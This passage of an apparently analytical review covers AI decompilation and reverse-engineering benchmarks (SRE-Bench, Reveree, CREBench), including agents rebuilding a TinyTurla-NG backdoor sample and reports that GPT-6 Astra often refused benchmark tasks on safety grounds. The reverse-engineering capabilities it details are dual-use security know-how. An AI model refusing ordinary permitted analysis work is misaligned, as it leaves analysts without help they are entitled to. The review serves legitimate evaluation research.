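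Among the rebuilt programs, 24.8% of those originally compiled at `-O3` reproduced some behaviour, compared with 8.6% of those compiled without optimisation, even though the unoptimised code was the easiest to read after decompiling. This may be because the test functions are small and an optimising compiler can calculate some of their results in advance, so the decompiled program only has to print the right number. Larger programs may not show the same pattern.

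Yoda, Li and colleagues (2026) tested decompilation without a repair loop in *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation*, using 318 real programs from OpenWrt, an open-source system for routers. ChatGPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote C from the disassembly, and about 18% of their output compiled. For LLM4Decompile, which works on single functions, 0.9% did. The study based its "behavioural similarity" score on patterns in the source text and didn't run the rebuilt programs to compare their behaviour.

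### Why the rebuilt programs go wrong

One DeBench function takes five signed integers and returns the position of the first one that isn't greater than zero. Angr decompiled it into a tidy chain of conditions but declared the parameters as unsigned, so the rebuilt function reads −1 as 4,294,967,295, which is greater than zero, and moves on to the next number. Ghidra's version includes the awkward expression `return (0 < e) + 4` but gives the right answer.

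Liu, Huang and colleagues inspected 60 failures by hand, 12 from each decompiler, and described four kinds.

| Kind of failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Wrong types | The code builds, but calculations or comparisons give different results, as in Angr's version above. This was the most common kind |
| Lost C++ structure | The decompiler doesn't rebuild the tables that C++ programs use to find an object's functions, so the program calls the wrong address or crashes |
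| Wrong symbols | A reference to a function or piece of data leads somewhere else, or the linker can't resolve it |
| Missing side effects | A function's only visible effect is something like a log message, and the test run produces nothing to compare |

The last kind is a gap in the measurement and doesn't necessarily mean that the decompiled code is wrong.

Wrong symbols were a particular problem on 64-bit ARM processors, where about 30% of repair attempts ended in a linker failure, compared with 4% to 8% on the other processors. An ARM instruction is too short to hold a full address, so compilers typically use one instruction to get the address of a 4,096-byte page of memory and another to add the position within it. If the decompiler leaves this as plain arithmetic, the rebuilt code contains a number that was a valid address only in the original program, and the repair model can't determine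 what was at that address.

C++ objects defeated every combination of decompiler and model. None of the rebuilt programs in this group reproduced any behaviour.

DeBench may be easier than real work in some ways, because the programs are small and half the binaries still have their debugging information. The repair models were weaker than the best models of late 2026. More importantly, they received compiler errors but never the rebuilt program's output. A model that changed a type to fix a compiler error could not detect that the program now printed the wrong number.

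### Repairing code with feedback

AutoDecompiler, from June 2026, provides that missing information to a model, which gets up to three attempts at each function. After a failed attempt, the model receives the compiler's errors, details of the crash, or the failed test with the expected output. In one example, the model's first version returned "00000000" for an empty string, while the original returns "None". After receiving this result, the model added a check for empty input.

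Liu, Sun and colleagues report that the 6.7-billion-parameter version, working from IDA's pseudocode, passed the tests for an average of 79% of functions across HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short exercises. SK2Decompile, which makes only one attempt, passed 64%. Feedback also helps models with no special training. DeepSeek-V4 improved from 72% to 84% on HumanEval and from 61% to 67% on MBPP when used with DecLLM, an existing repair loop that uses compiler errors and runtime results.

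Using reinforcement learning to teach AutoDecompiler to use the feedback raised its HumanEval score from 73% to 94%, but its MBPP score only from 62% to 65%, with three attempts allowed both before and after training. The HumanEval score fell to 65% when the binaries came from the Clang compiler instead of GCC, and to 51% when the pseudocode came from Ghidra instead of IDA.

The same tests appear to guide the repairs and determine the score. A model can make a function pass those tests while it still fails on other inputs, so these gains probably overstate the improvement in behaviour. An analyst who can safely run the original binary can get the correct output for any input, and so can use some inputs for repair and keep others for a final check.

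Symbolic execution, which exposed differences that fuzzing missed, can also provide evidence for repairs, and it covers many inputs at once. In *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?*, Feng and Saha (2025) used this evidence to help models restore C programs whose source code had been obfuscated, or deliberately made hard to read. They ran the symbolic execution tool KLEE on the original programs, then fine-tuned models with and without its path conditions and test inputs. For GPT-4.1-mini, adding this evidence raised the behaviour score from 86.1 to 94.7 on programs with obfuscated arithmetic, and by 6 to 7 points on three other kinds of obfuscation.

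This is weak support for repairing decompiled binaries. The models worked on source code, and the evidence came from the clean originals, which an analyst wouldn't have. The score also compares only the number of test cases KLEE generates for each program. A version of `withdraw` that added the payment to the balance would have the same two paths as the original, so it could get a full score. Training mattered too, since the share of GPT-4.1-mini's programs that compiled fell from about 92% to 74% when Feng and Saha gave it the evidence without fine-tuning.

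*Decaf* (Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz, May 2026) uses the compiler differently. A 22-billion-parameter model rewrites Ghidra's pseudocode 32 times, with some randomness so that the versions differ. Decaf compiles every version and discards those that fail to compile. If one compiles to the same bytes as the original function, Decaf chooses it. Otherwise, a second model compares each version's instructions with the original's and picks the version most likely to be equivalent.

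One example is a function that splits an area into two whole-number dimensions. For an area of 10, the original returns 5 and 2. LLM4Decompile's version leaves out the check that the dimensions multiply to the right area, so it stops early and returns 3 and 3. Decaf chose a version that includes the check and rejected others, including one that returns 4 and 2.

On stripped ExeBench functions compiled at `-O2`, a single attempt by Decaf passed the tests for 59.1% of functions, and choosing among 32 attempts raised this to 83.9%. The share whose compiled bytes matched the original rose from 38.0% to 70.9%. Decaf doesn't use the tests to choose, so they are a fairer check of its output than of AutoDecompiler's. Most of the gain came from compiling the attempts and comparing their bytes with the original's. Picking the closest match passed the tests for 81.1% of functions without the second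 model.

Part of the difficulty comes from how tools export their pseudocode. Shypula and colleagues wrote an exporter for Ghidra that declares the functions, types and global variables its pseudocode refers to. With this change alone, the share of Ghidra's functions that passed rose from 34.2% to 80.3%. Decaf's output is therefore only slightly more often correct than Ghidra's, and its main benefit is that it looks more like the original source.

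### Matching the original bytes

Decaf's idea of an exact match comes from an older practice called *matching decompilation*, in which people try to write source code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original binary. Video game enthusiasts have used it for years to reconstruct lost source code.

In the payment program, the instruction that jumps to the refusal is the two bytes `7C 08`. If a decompiled version of `withdraw` wrongly refuses a payment equal to the whole balance, the compiler produces `7E 08` instead. A test would catch this mistake only if it used that exact amount, but comparing the bytes catches it immediately.

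Matching also keeps errors from accumulating, because a complete rebuilt program that is identical to the original behaves identically, however many functions it has. An agent can work towards a match for hours without a person judging the results, because each attempt either matches or doesn't.

But the check has limits:

- It requires the original compiler and settings. When Shypula and colleagues recompiled with Clang code that had come from GCC, they found no exact matches, and the share of functions that passed the tests fell from 83.9% to 70.5%.
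- A function that doesn't match may still be correct, because different instructions can do the same thing.
- Matching says nothing about names. The code would match equally well if the model called the balance `stock_level`.
- Decaf compares functions before the linker has filled in addresses, so it ignores those bytes. A match at this stage doesn't confirm that a call leads to the right function, although comparing the finished programs would.

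### Programs rebuilt in 2026

TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, published in October 2026, reports that projects to decompile GoldenEye 007, Super Smash Bros. Melee and Halo: Combat Evolved had all reached major milestones within a few weeks. Most of the game projects in the news were matching decompilations. Volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of these games, and AI agents were largely finishing the last part.

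A developer using 17 agents also rebuilt a playable version of a 2009 Call of Duty game from its compiled program. A playable game is evidence that its main parts work together, but a much weaker check than matching bytes. A player may never reach the code that handles a damaged save file, for example.

*AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Intezer rebuilt the messaging app Slack, Apple's file manager Finder, and a sample of the TinyTurla-NG backdoor. Intezer did not require the rebuilt programs to match the originals byte for byte. For the backdoor, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 directed the work and Moonshot's Kimi K3 assisted, and they produced about 3,100 lines of source code.

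| TinyTurla-NG | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Size in bytes | 291,840 | 296,960 |
| Functions | 1,041 | 1,072 |

BinDiff, a tool that compares the structure of two binaries, matched 1,034 of the original functions and rated the pair 92.8% similar. Intezer's researchers describe this as "a statement about shape". Changing `7C 08` to `7E 08` in one function would hardly affect such a score. The score may also overstate the agents' success. 3,100 lines is only about three per function, so many of the functions probably came from standard code that the compiler adds to every program.

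Intezer therefore checked behaviour separately. Its system translated each original function and its rebuilt version into Binary Ninja's high-level form, which resembles pseudocode, and compared the two. This can reveal a changed condition or constant that BinDiff's overall score would not show. However, the comparison relies on the decompiler's output for both versions and does not replace running them on the same inputs.

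The Slack client ran well enough for the researchers to add a text-completion feature. Slack's server software isn't available to download, so the agents wrote a compatible server from the documentation and the real app's network traffic. If they misunderstood how Slack's server behaves, the rebuilt client could work with their server but fail with Slack's. The rebuilt Finder still has gaps in handling files stored online, showing whether files have synced, and working with other macOS services.

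## Unknown programs of realistic size: SRE-Bench

Analysts rarely need to rebuild a whole program. Someone cleaning an infected server wants a tool that removes the malware and leaves everything else alone, and someone with an archive in an undocumented format wants the files inside it. Both have to understand a large, unfamiliar program, but only well enough to do the job.

SRE-Bench tests agents on jobs like these. Reverse-engineering experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing its 19 programs, which average about 16,900 lines of code (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026, *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*). The source code is private, so the models should not have seen it in training. The benchmark came out in August 2026, and a revised version of the paper adds much stronger models.

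### Five kinds of program

| Program | What the agent gets besides the binary | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Client for an encrypted network protocol | Five partial recordings of traffic | A client that takes a live server through every stage of the protocol |
| Dungeon game played in a terminal | The player's manual | Sequences of player actions that trigger six hidden behaviours |
| Compressor with its own archive format | Six archives and their passwords | A decoder that restores the original files byte for byte |
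| Simulated malware | Nothing | A cleanup tool that removes six kinds of malicious change |
| Firmware for an invented microcontroller | A console connected to an emulated device | Step-by-step control of the device |

Each binary has six tasks, which a program grades, so nobody has to judge whether a name or a summary is good enough. A cleanup tool earns a point for one kind of malicious change only if it removes the change, keeps harmless data intact and stops the behaviour from coming back. If it alters anything that was there before the infection, it scores zero on all six tasks.

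A full score is therefore strong evidence that the agent understood the relevant parts of the program, but a low score is weaker evidence that it didn't, because an agent can understand the malware and still write a careless cleanup tool. When Spence and colleagues added one sentence to the malware prompt explaining how the grader judges a cleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 completed all six tasks in 82.1% of attempts across the whole benchmark, up from 76.3%.

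Sixteen of the programs come in 16 builds each. Eight are unprotected and cover every combination of three choices: optimised or not, stripped or not, and dynamically or statically linked. A dynamically linked program uses functions such as `puts` from the system, so their names survive stripping. A statically linked program contains its own copies, and stripping removes their names. The other eight builds are optimised, stripped, statically linked and *protected*, meaning the developers altered them to hinder analysis without changing what they do. The three firmware programs have two builds each, bringing the total to 262 binaries and 1,572 tasks.

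The agents worked in isolated containers with the analysis tools Ghidra, radare2 and angr, the debugger GDB, and programs that record a binary's system and library calls. They also had specialised tools for jobs such as reading network traffic and solving equations. They received no feedback on their scores. Vals AI, the evaluation company that hosts the benchmark, reports on its leaderboard, *SRE Bench* (2026), that nearly every run used disassembly and decompilation whether or not the model did well, so access to tools doesn't explain the differences between models.

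The developers also had agents look for shortcuts in unfinished versions. In one early build, the binary contained the internal name of a hidden game behaviour as readable text. An agent found the code that triggers the behaviour by searching for text, much as one could identify `withdraw` from the string "insufficient funds". The developers removed the string and added a check that rejects any build with a similar leak.

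### Small programs and familiar ones

Earlier benchmarks for agents used much smaller programs. AgentRE-Bench has 13 programs averaging 64 lines, and CrackMeBench has 12 averaging 36 lines. CREBench, a cryptography benchmark, has 432 test cases built from 48 programs averaging 526 lines, but 39 of those programs are slightly modified open-source code. Other benchmarks reuse challenges from hacking competitions, so a model may recall the published solutions.

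Spence and colleagues tested whether size and familiarity matter by giving two models the same kind of task with three compressors, each in the eight unprotected builds.

| Compressor | Model | Fully solved | Cost per build | Time per build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, written from scratch | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 8 | $0.90 | 4.5 minutes |
| | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | $1.60 | 7 minutes |
| Modified gzip | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 8 | $2.19 | 10 minutes |
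| | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | $2.78 | 11 minutes |
| SRE-Bench compressor | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 8 | $31.45 | 95 minutes |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 | 97 minutes |

Both models solved every build of the small compressor within minutes, although no model could have seen the program before. At about 1,100 lines, it is twice the size of the average CREBench program and at least 17 times the size of the average program in AgentRE-Bench or CrackMeBench. A high score on those benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that an agent could handle a program of realistic size.

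The gzip variant differs from the public program in only about 200 lines, and both models solved it almost as easily. Spence and colleagues conclude that recognising a program can substitute for analysing it. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate familiarity from difficulty. The SRE-Bench compressor combines six modified compression methods with its own error correction, so it would probably be harder than gzip even if its source were public. A cleaner test would use a new program as simple as gzip. Recognising gzip is a legitimate skill that a human analyst would also use, but it doesn't help with malware that nobody has seen before.

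### Scores with the public safeguards on

Spence and colleagues first tested eight models as customers would get them, with the safeguards that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. Each model ran at its highest reasoning effort in the same simple agent software. Runs were limited to 500 steps or six hours.

| Model | Binaries graded | Average score out of 6 | Fully solved | As a share of those graded | As a share of all 262 |
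|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 5.55 | 149 | 82.3% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 3.69 | 80 | 31.5% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 2.58 | 60 | 26.9% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 1.91 | 32 | 12.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 1.02 | 10 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 262 | 0.85 | 2 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0.21 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

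The number of graded binaries varies because some runs produced nothing to grade. Some runs, mostly Grok's, exceeded the amount of text the model can handle at once. GPT-6 Astra often refused the task on safety grounds. The paper leaves these runs out of its averages, while Vals AI's leaderboard counts them as zero. On the six firmware binaries, for example, Sol's average score is 6.00 in the paper and 5.00 on the leaderboard, because one of its runs has no grade.

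The choice matters most for Astra, which solved 82.3% of the binaries it was graded on but 56.9% of the whole set. Astra has no graded runs for games or firmware, which account for 70 of its 81 missing binaries. The firmware task resembles an attack, since the agent has to take control of a locked device, but the danger in a dungeon game is less clear.

The lower percentage better reflects what a customer would have got from Astra, because a refusal doesn't help an analyst. The higher one is closer to what the model can do, but it leaves out the games, which were Astra's weakest area when it was allowed to attempt them.

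In Decompile-Diverge, 71% of the short library functions that GLM-5.2 refined matched the originals. On SRE-Bench, it solved no binary completely and earned no points on 83% of them, although it cost $26.60 per binary, about twice as much as Astra. A model that can rewrite single functions can evidently still fail to find and combine the right ones in a program of 17,000 lines.

### The same benchmark without safeguards or spending limits

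OpenAI and Anthropic also ran the benchmark internally with their own agent software, Codex and Claude Code, with the safeguards off and no limit on spending. Each model attempted every binary four times at its maximum reasoning effort. An attempt succeeds only if it completes all six tasks. *Pass@1* is the average success rate of a single attempt, and *pass@4* is the share of binaries with at least one successful attempt out of four.

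| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 56.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 61.8% |

Sol's success rate rose from 31.5% of graded binaries in the public tests to 55.8% here. The safeguards, the budget and the agent software all changed at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Reasoning effort alone has a large effect. Astra's pass@1 was 52.3% at its lowest setting and 72.2% at medium, and Sol's was only 5.8% at medium.

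Scores from the two settings are easy to mix up. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists SRE-Bench scores of 88.0% for Astra, 55.9% for Sol and 12.5% for Claude Opus 5. The Astra and Sol scores come from runs without safeguards, while the Opus 5 score matches its result in the public tests, where Sol scored 31.5%. This makes the gap between Sol and Opus 5 look more than twice as large as it was when both worked under the same conditions.

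### What made a binary hard

The kind of program mattered much more than how the developers had compiled it. The table shows pass@1 in the internal tests, averaged over the four programming languages. It omits firmware, which has only six binaries.

| Model | Protocol | File format | Game | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 100% | 68% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 100% | 54% | 84% |
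| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 94% | 13% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98% | 100% | 5% | 8% |

Mythos almost always succeeded with protocols and file formats and almost never with games or malware. The difference may be largely due to how easily an agent can notice its own mistakes. An agent working on the file format can compress a file with the original program, run its decoder on the result and check that the output matches the original file. The hidden behaviours in the games produce no message or sound, so an agent that has misread a condition may see nothing unusual. Spence and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the tasks differ in other ways too.

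Requiring all six tasks also makes the results on games look worse. In the public tests, Sol fully solved no games, but it found 3.5 of the six hidden behaviours on average.

Optimisation and static linking, which make manual analysis much harder, had almost no effect on the four strongest models in the public tests. The weaker models lost 17% to 41% of their score on optimised builds. These comparisons avoid the survivorship bias found in function naming because they use the same programs and tasks at both settings.

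Most models did best on C programs. Spence and colleagues suggest that this is partly because decompilers produce C-like output, whereas Go and Rust programs contain more supporting code that the programmer didn't write. Astra's highest average was on Go (5.89) and its lowest on C (5.22), but those averages leave out the games. In the internal tests, which include games but not firmware in these figures, Astra succeeded in about 90% of its attempts at C programs and 82% at Rust programs. The whole difference came from the Rust version of the game, which it solved in 36% of attempts. In the other three domains, it did at least as well on Rust as on C. Each domain had only one program per language, so the results can't show whether Rust itself was the problem.

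### What protection did

Spence and colleagues measured the effect of protection by comparing protected binaries with unprotected ones that were also optimised, stripped and statically linked. In the public tests, Sol's average score fell from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6 and Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. Every weaker model scored 0.33 or less. Astra's score fell by only 0.10, to 5.73.

Astra's average again includes no games, but the result also held in the internal tests, which did include them. There, Astra succeeded in 88.7% of attempts at unprotected binaries and between 82.8% and 90.6% at each of the eight kinds of protected build. In the public tests, protection raised the cost of each point Astra earned from $2.15 to $3.18, and the cost for Sol from $6.52 to $22.39.

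Mythos 5.1, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards, solved 53.9% of attempts at unprotected binaries in the internal tests and about 52% at protected ones. If that description is right, the underlying model can solve about half the protected binaries, and Fable's score of 0.32 is mostly due to the conditions of the public tests. The safeguards may have interfered without producing an outright refusal, or the step limit may have been too tight. The simpler agent software could also have played a part. The paper does not examine these explanations. An analyst using the public model would still have got the poor results, but those results don't show that the model can't understand protected code.

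### How much agents depend on names

Stripping, which removes a program's symbols, hurt the weaker models more than any other build choice. The four lowest-scoring models lost 50% to 71% of their score on stripped builds, while Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 lost 10% to 15%. Astra's average score was nearly the same on both kinds of build (5.39 and 5.36).

Before Astra's results were available, the *SRE-Bench* project page from DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, argued that agents seemed to be matching patterns more than reasoning about what code does, because optimisation and static linking made little difference to their performance. The revised paper similarly infers from the effects of stripping that current agents rely on names more than on reasoning about instructions.

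This fits the weakest models reasonably well, because they did poorly even with names and most of what they could do depended on having them. It fits the stronger models less well, because Sol kept at least 85% of its score without symbols and Astra kept all of it. Many of the tasks also leave little room for guessing. For example, a decoder that restores files byte for byte needs the right constants and the right order of steps, and a model couldn't get either from a familiar-looking name.

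There could be other reasons why optimisation has little effect on the scores. A decompiler undoes some of the optimiser's changes, and an agent can read hundreds of awkward functions without getting tired. Names help people too, so a lower score on stripped binaries shows that names carry information, but not that a model can't reason without them.

Astra may still benefit from names in ways its score doesn't show. Protection barely changed its score but made each point about 50% more expensive, and stripping could have a similar effect. The paper doesn't report costs for stripped and unstripped builds separately. It also doesn't test wrong function names, which are more dangerous than missing ones for an agent that reads its own earlier guesses.

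### Choosing among four attempts

Astra's pass@4 of 99.2% means that at least one of its four attempts was right for almost every binary. The benchmark's grader identified the right attempts, but an analyst with an unknown program has no such check.

| Correct attempts out of four | Number of binaries |
|---|---|
| 4 | 191 |
| 3 | 33 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 1 | 13 |
| 0 | 2 |

Both of Astra's scores follow from this table:

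pass@1 = (4 × 191 + 3 × 33 + 2 × 23 + 1 × 13) / (4 × 262) = 922 / 1,048 = 88.0%

pass@4 = (191 + 33 + 23 + 13) / 262 = 260 / 262 = 99.2%

The other 126 attempts failed. Eight of these were on the two binaries that Astra never solved, and the remaining 118 were spread over 69 binaries that it solved at least once. Running Astra four times helps only if the analyst can tell which answer to keep. An analyst who picked one of the four answers at random would be right 88.0% of the time, the same as with a single run, and only 57% of the time on those 69 binaries.

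An analyst could pick the most common answer among the four attempts. This would work for the 33 binaries with three correct attempts. For the 23 with two, it works if the two wrong attempts differ from each other, and otherwise leaves a tie. For the 13 with only one, at best all four answers differ, and the analyst would again have to guess. Voting would raise the success rate from 88.0% to between 90% and 95.5%, as long as correct answers can be recognised as equivalent. That isn't always easy, because two correct decoders may share no code, and two different sequences of moves may trigger the same hidden behaviour.

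The failed attempts also get most of the tasks right. Astra completed 97.0% of the individual tasks across all its attempts. Since the successful attempts completed every task, the failed ones must have completed about three quarters of theirs on average, or between four and five out of six. The analyst is therefore choosing between a correct solution and one with a fault in one or two places, much like two reports on `withdraw` that differ only on whether a customer can spend the whole balance.

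The choice is harder for some jobs than for others. Astra failed only one of its 256 attempts at file formats, and a test with a known file might well have exposed that failure. The games account for 81 of the 126 failures, and the Rust game alone for 41. Answers about the games are also the hardest to check, because nothing visible happens when a hidden behaviour starts.

Malware accounts for another 30. A faulty cleanup tool could leave something behind that reinstalls the malware, or damage files the customer needs. An analyst can run each tool on a disposable copy of an infected machine and compare the files and running processes with a backup from before the infection. This would catch most visible damage, but it might miss a component that only becomes active later, and in a real incident there may be no clean backup.

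Spence and colleagues suggest a test in which the agent has to choose one of its four answers before any is graded. Until someone runs it, Astra's pass@4 is an upper bound on what an analyst could get from four attempts.

### How far the results reach

The 262 binaries are builds of only 19 programs. The four games also behave identically, though each has its own source code. One program could therefore account for a difference of a few points between two models, just as one game accounts for Astra's lower success rate on Rust.

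Spence and colleagues acknowledge that 19 programs is a small number and that much real software is far larger, with hundreds of thousands or millions of lines. Results at 17,000 lines may not hold for such programs, partly because a model may not be able to read the whole program at once. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) examines this limit with real binaries.

Keeping the programs private protects the benchmark from contamination, but outside researchers can't inspect the tasks. They can only ask the benchmark's developers to run a model. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-wrote the paper, and OpenAI and Anthropic ran the no-safeguards tests of their own models. Automatic grading limits how much their involvement could have influenced the scores, though an independent rerun would be better evidence.

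The benchmark also has little room left to measure improvement. In the first results, from August 2026, the best model fully solved less than a third of the graded binaries. Astra has now solved all but two at least once, so stronger models can improve mainly by solving the same binaries more reliably. The published tests don't include GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new model for the hardest projects.

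## The stage at which agents stop understanding: Reveree

An SRE-Bench score doesn't show why an agent failed a task. The agent may have misread the file at the start, or it may have worked out everything except one constant. Most other tests of agents reveal even less. They use challenges from *capture-the-flag* (CTF) competitions, in which contestants analyse a program to find secret text called a flag. The usual score is the *solve rate*, the share of challenges for which the agent submitted the right flag.

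Solve rate gives an agent that stops one step short of the flag the same zero as one that never opened the file. It also can't separate models on a challenge that they all fail. Contestants publish their solutions, so contamination is a risk too. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a way to score the whole record of a run, so that a failure can be traced to a particular stage of the work.

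### Eight stages from triage to answer

Suppose a small practice program asks for a secret word. It combines each letter with 23 using XOR, an operation that undoes itself when repeated with the same number, and compares the results with a stored list. Reveree would divide the work as follows.

| Stage | What the agent does in this example | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Identifies the file as a 64-bit Linux program | Rule |
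| Surface mapping | Disassembles or decompiles it | Rule, or the judge if the output is unclear |
| Control flow | Finds the comparison that decides between "correct" and "wrong" | Judge |
| Recognising the algorithm | Notices the loop that combines each letter with 23 | Judge |
| Naming the algorithm | Calls it an XOR cipher | Judge |
| Extracting the constraints | States that the word has 12 letters, and what each must equal after the XOR | Judge |
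| Solver | Writes a script that applies XOR to the stored list | Rule |
| Answer | Submits the right word | Rule |

The rules search the commands the agent ran and the output it received, so an agent that only mentions a disassembler in its plan gets no credit for using one.

Understanding leaves no such trace, so a language model judges those stages. It receives a short description of the solution and the record of the run, but not the flag or any sign of whether the agent succeeded, because it might otherwise infer understanding from a correct answer. For every stage it credits, the judge must quote the step that shows understanding.

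One of the paper's authors, who has eight years of reverse-engineering experience, labelled 15 runs independently. The expert agreed with all 60 of the judge's verdicts on triage, surface mapping, solvers and answers, and with 53 of 60 (88.3%) on the comprehension stages. Agreement was lowest on extracting constraints, at 12 out of 15. In six of the seven disagreements, the judge denied credit that the expert gave, and four of those six came from a single successful run, so Reveree's comprehension figures may be somewhat too low. The check was small and relied on one expert, who was not independent of the project.

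### Where runs on hard challenges diverge

Benkraouda and colleagues tested four Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7) and five from OpenAI (GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex). All nine worked inside D-CIPHER, agent software in which a planner gives instructions to other agents that run the tools. Of the 88 public challenges, 27 came from picoCTF, a competition for high school students, and 61 from the harder NYU-CTF. With the standard prompt, Opus 4.7 solved 93% of the picoCTF challenges and 48% of the NYU-CTF ones.

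The table shows the percentage of runs that reached each stage, whether or not they had reached the earlier ones.

| Stage | NYU-CTF, solved | NYU-CTF, unsolved | picoCTF, solved | picoCTF, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Surface mapping | 64 | 82 | 6 | 36 |
| Control flow | 54 | 54 | 67 | 82 |
| Recognising the algorithm | 76 | 46 | 77 | 95 |
| Naming the algorithm | 44 | 21 | 41 | 69 |
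| Extracting the constraints | 49 | 19 | 59 | 80 |
| Solver | 81 | 54 | 71 | 92 |

On NYU-CTF, solved and unsolved runs were equally likely to understand the control flow. At the next stage, 76% of solved runs recognised the algorithm, but only 46% of unsolved runs did. The gap was also 30 points for extracting the constraints, which 49% of solved runs and 19% of unsolved runs managed. More of the unsolved runs had disassembled or decompiled the code, so they had not neglected to look at it.

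In more than half the failed runs, the agent also wrote a solver. It had extracted the constraints in only 19% of failed runs, so in at least 35% it wrote a solver without showing that it had worked out what conditions the answer had to meet. In the practice program, this would be like writing a script to search for the word without knowing about the XOR.

But in half of the successful runs, the agent never showed that it knew the constraints either. An agent may be able to get the flag from some programs by running them and watching the memory, and the judge may also have missed some understanding. Extracting the constraints clearly helps, but not every successful agent does it.

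A bigger problem is that the solved and unsolved runs are mostly attempts at different challenges. A program with a familiar algorithm is easier to recognise and probably easier in other ways too, so part of the gap may be due to differences in difficulty. Comparing solved and unsolved runs on the same challenge would be fairer, much as REFORGE compared each function with itself across optimisation levels, but Benkraouda and colleagues don't report this.

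Agents get stuck later in *CREBench*, a cryptography benchmark (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), than they do in Reveree. They receive Ghidra's pseudocode and have to identify a cipher, extract its key, rewrite the encryption in Python, and find the input that the program accepts. Even weak models earned points for identifying the cipher and extracting the key, but their scores dropped sharply on the last two tasks. An agent that knows it is looking for a cipher has less to recognise, which may explain the difference from Reveree.

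Agents in CREBench still misidentified unfamiliar ciphers. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly answered "AES" 306 times, often for ciphers whose overall structure is similar to that of AES. An agent can therefore notice the right features of a program and still draw the wrong conclusion.

Some failures happen after the agent has understood enough. In Reveree, Codex reached 62% of the stages on average, more than any other model, but had the lowest solve rate, at 45%. It gave up in 98% of its failures. David and Gervais (2026) describe a related problem in *CrackMeBench*, where some agents found the code that checks the password but kept exploring until their five minutes ran out. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the benchmark's 12 newly written programs, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven. David and Gervais attribute part of the gap to GPT-5.5 being quicker to turn its findings into a short script and submit the result.

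### Solving the easy challenges without analysis

On picoCTF, by contrast, unsolved runs reached every analysis stage more often than solved runs did. Only 6% of solved runs used a disassembler or decompiler.

The main reason is that most of these challenges are easy and come with source code. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) describes the solutions to several Python challenges from the same collection. In one, the solver replaces a command that runs hidden text with one that prints it. In another, the solver disables a line that makes the program quit early. An agent can do either without understanding the rest of the program. The few challenges that agents failed probably lacked such a shortcut, so the agents had to do more analysis before they got stuck.

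These solutions are legitimate, but they are little evidence of whether a model can understand a binary. A benchmark that pooled the two collections into one solve rate would count deleting a line of Python the same as working out an unknown algorithm from machine code.

### Recalled flags and renamed challenges

Benkraouda and colleagues also tested directly for memorization by giving models only the description of each challenge, with no files or tools, and asking for the flag. Opus 4.7 reproduced two of the 27 picoCTF flags exactly (7.4%). Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 each got at least four consecutive characters right in 25.9% of the flags, and Codex did so in 18.5%. A partial match is weaker evidence of memorization, because a flag may contain a word that a model could guess from the description. On NYU-CTF, no model reproduced a whole flag, and partial matches never exceeded 3.3%.

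They then took the challenges that each model had solved, changed either the name or the wording of the description, and ran the agent again. The table shows how many percentage points each model's solve rate fell on the ones from NYU-CTF.

| Model | New name | New description |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5 | 30.0 | 25.0 |

On picoCTF, no model lost more than about five points. The losses were therefore largest on the collection whose flags the models couldn't recall. A model might remember the method for a challenge without remembering its flag, and a new name could make the method harder to recall. The original name may also have been a useful hint.

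Chance is another possible explanation. Every challenge in this test had been solved once, so the starting rate was 100% and could only fall. Some of those solves were probably lucky, especially on the harder collection, and the model would have failed those challenges on a second run even with the old name. In the results of Spence and colleagues, when GPT-6 Astra had solved an SRE-Bench binary in one attempt, another attempt at the same binary failed about 8% of the time, which is close to the loss for Opus 4.7. GPT-5's 30-point loss looks too large to be the same effect, but a less reliable model would also lose more by chance. The percentages suggest that GPT-5 had solved only about 20 challenges, so 30 points would be about six of them.

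Running the unchanged challenges a second time would have distinguished between the two explanations. Honarvar and colleagues repeated their runs five times for each version of a challenge and found that renaming the variables, functions and classes had little effect on nine models. They used Python source code and chose challenges that models could already solve, so their result doesn't show what happens with hard binaries.

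### What agents do when they are stuck

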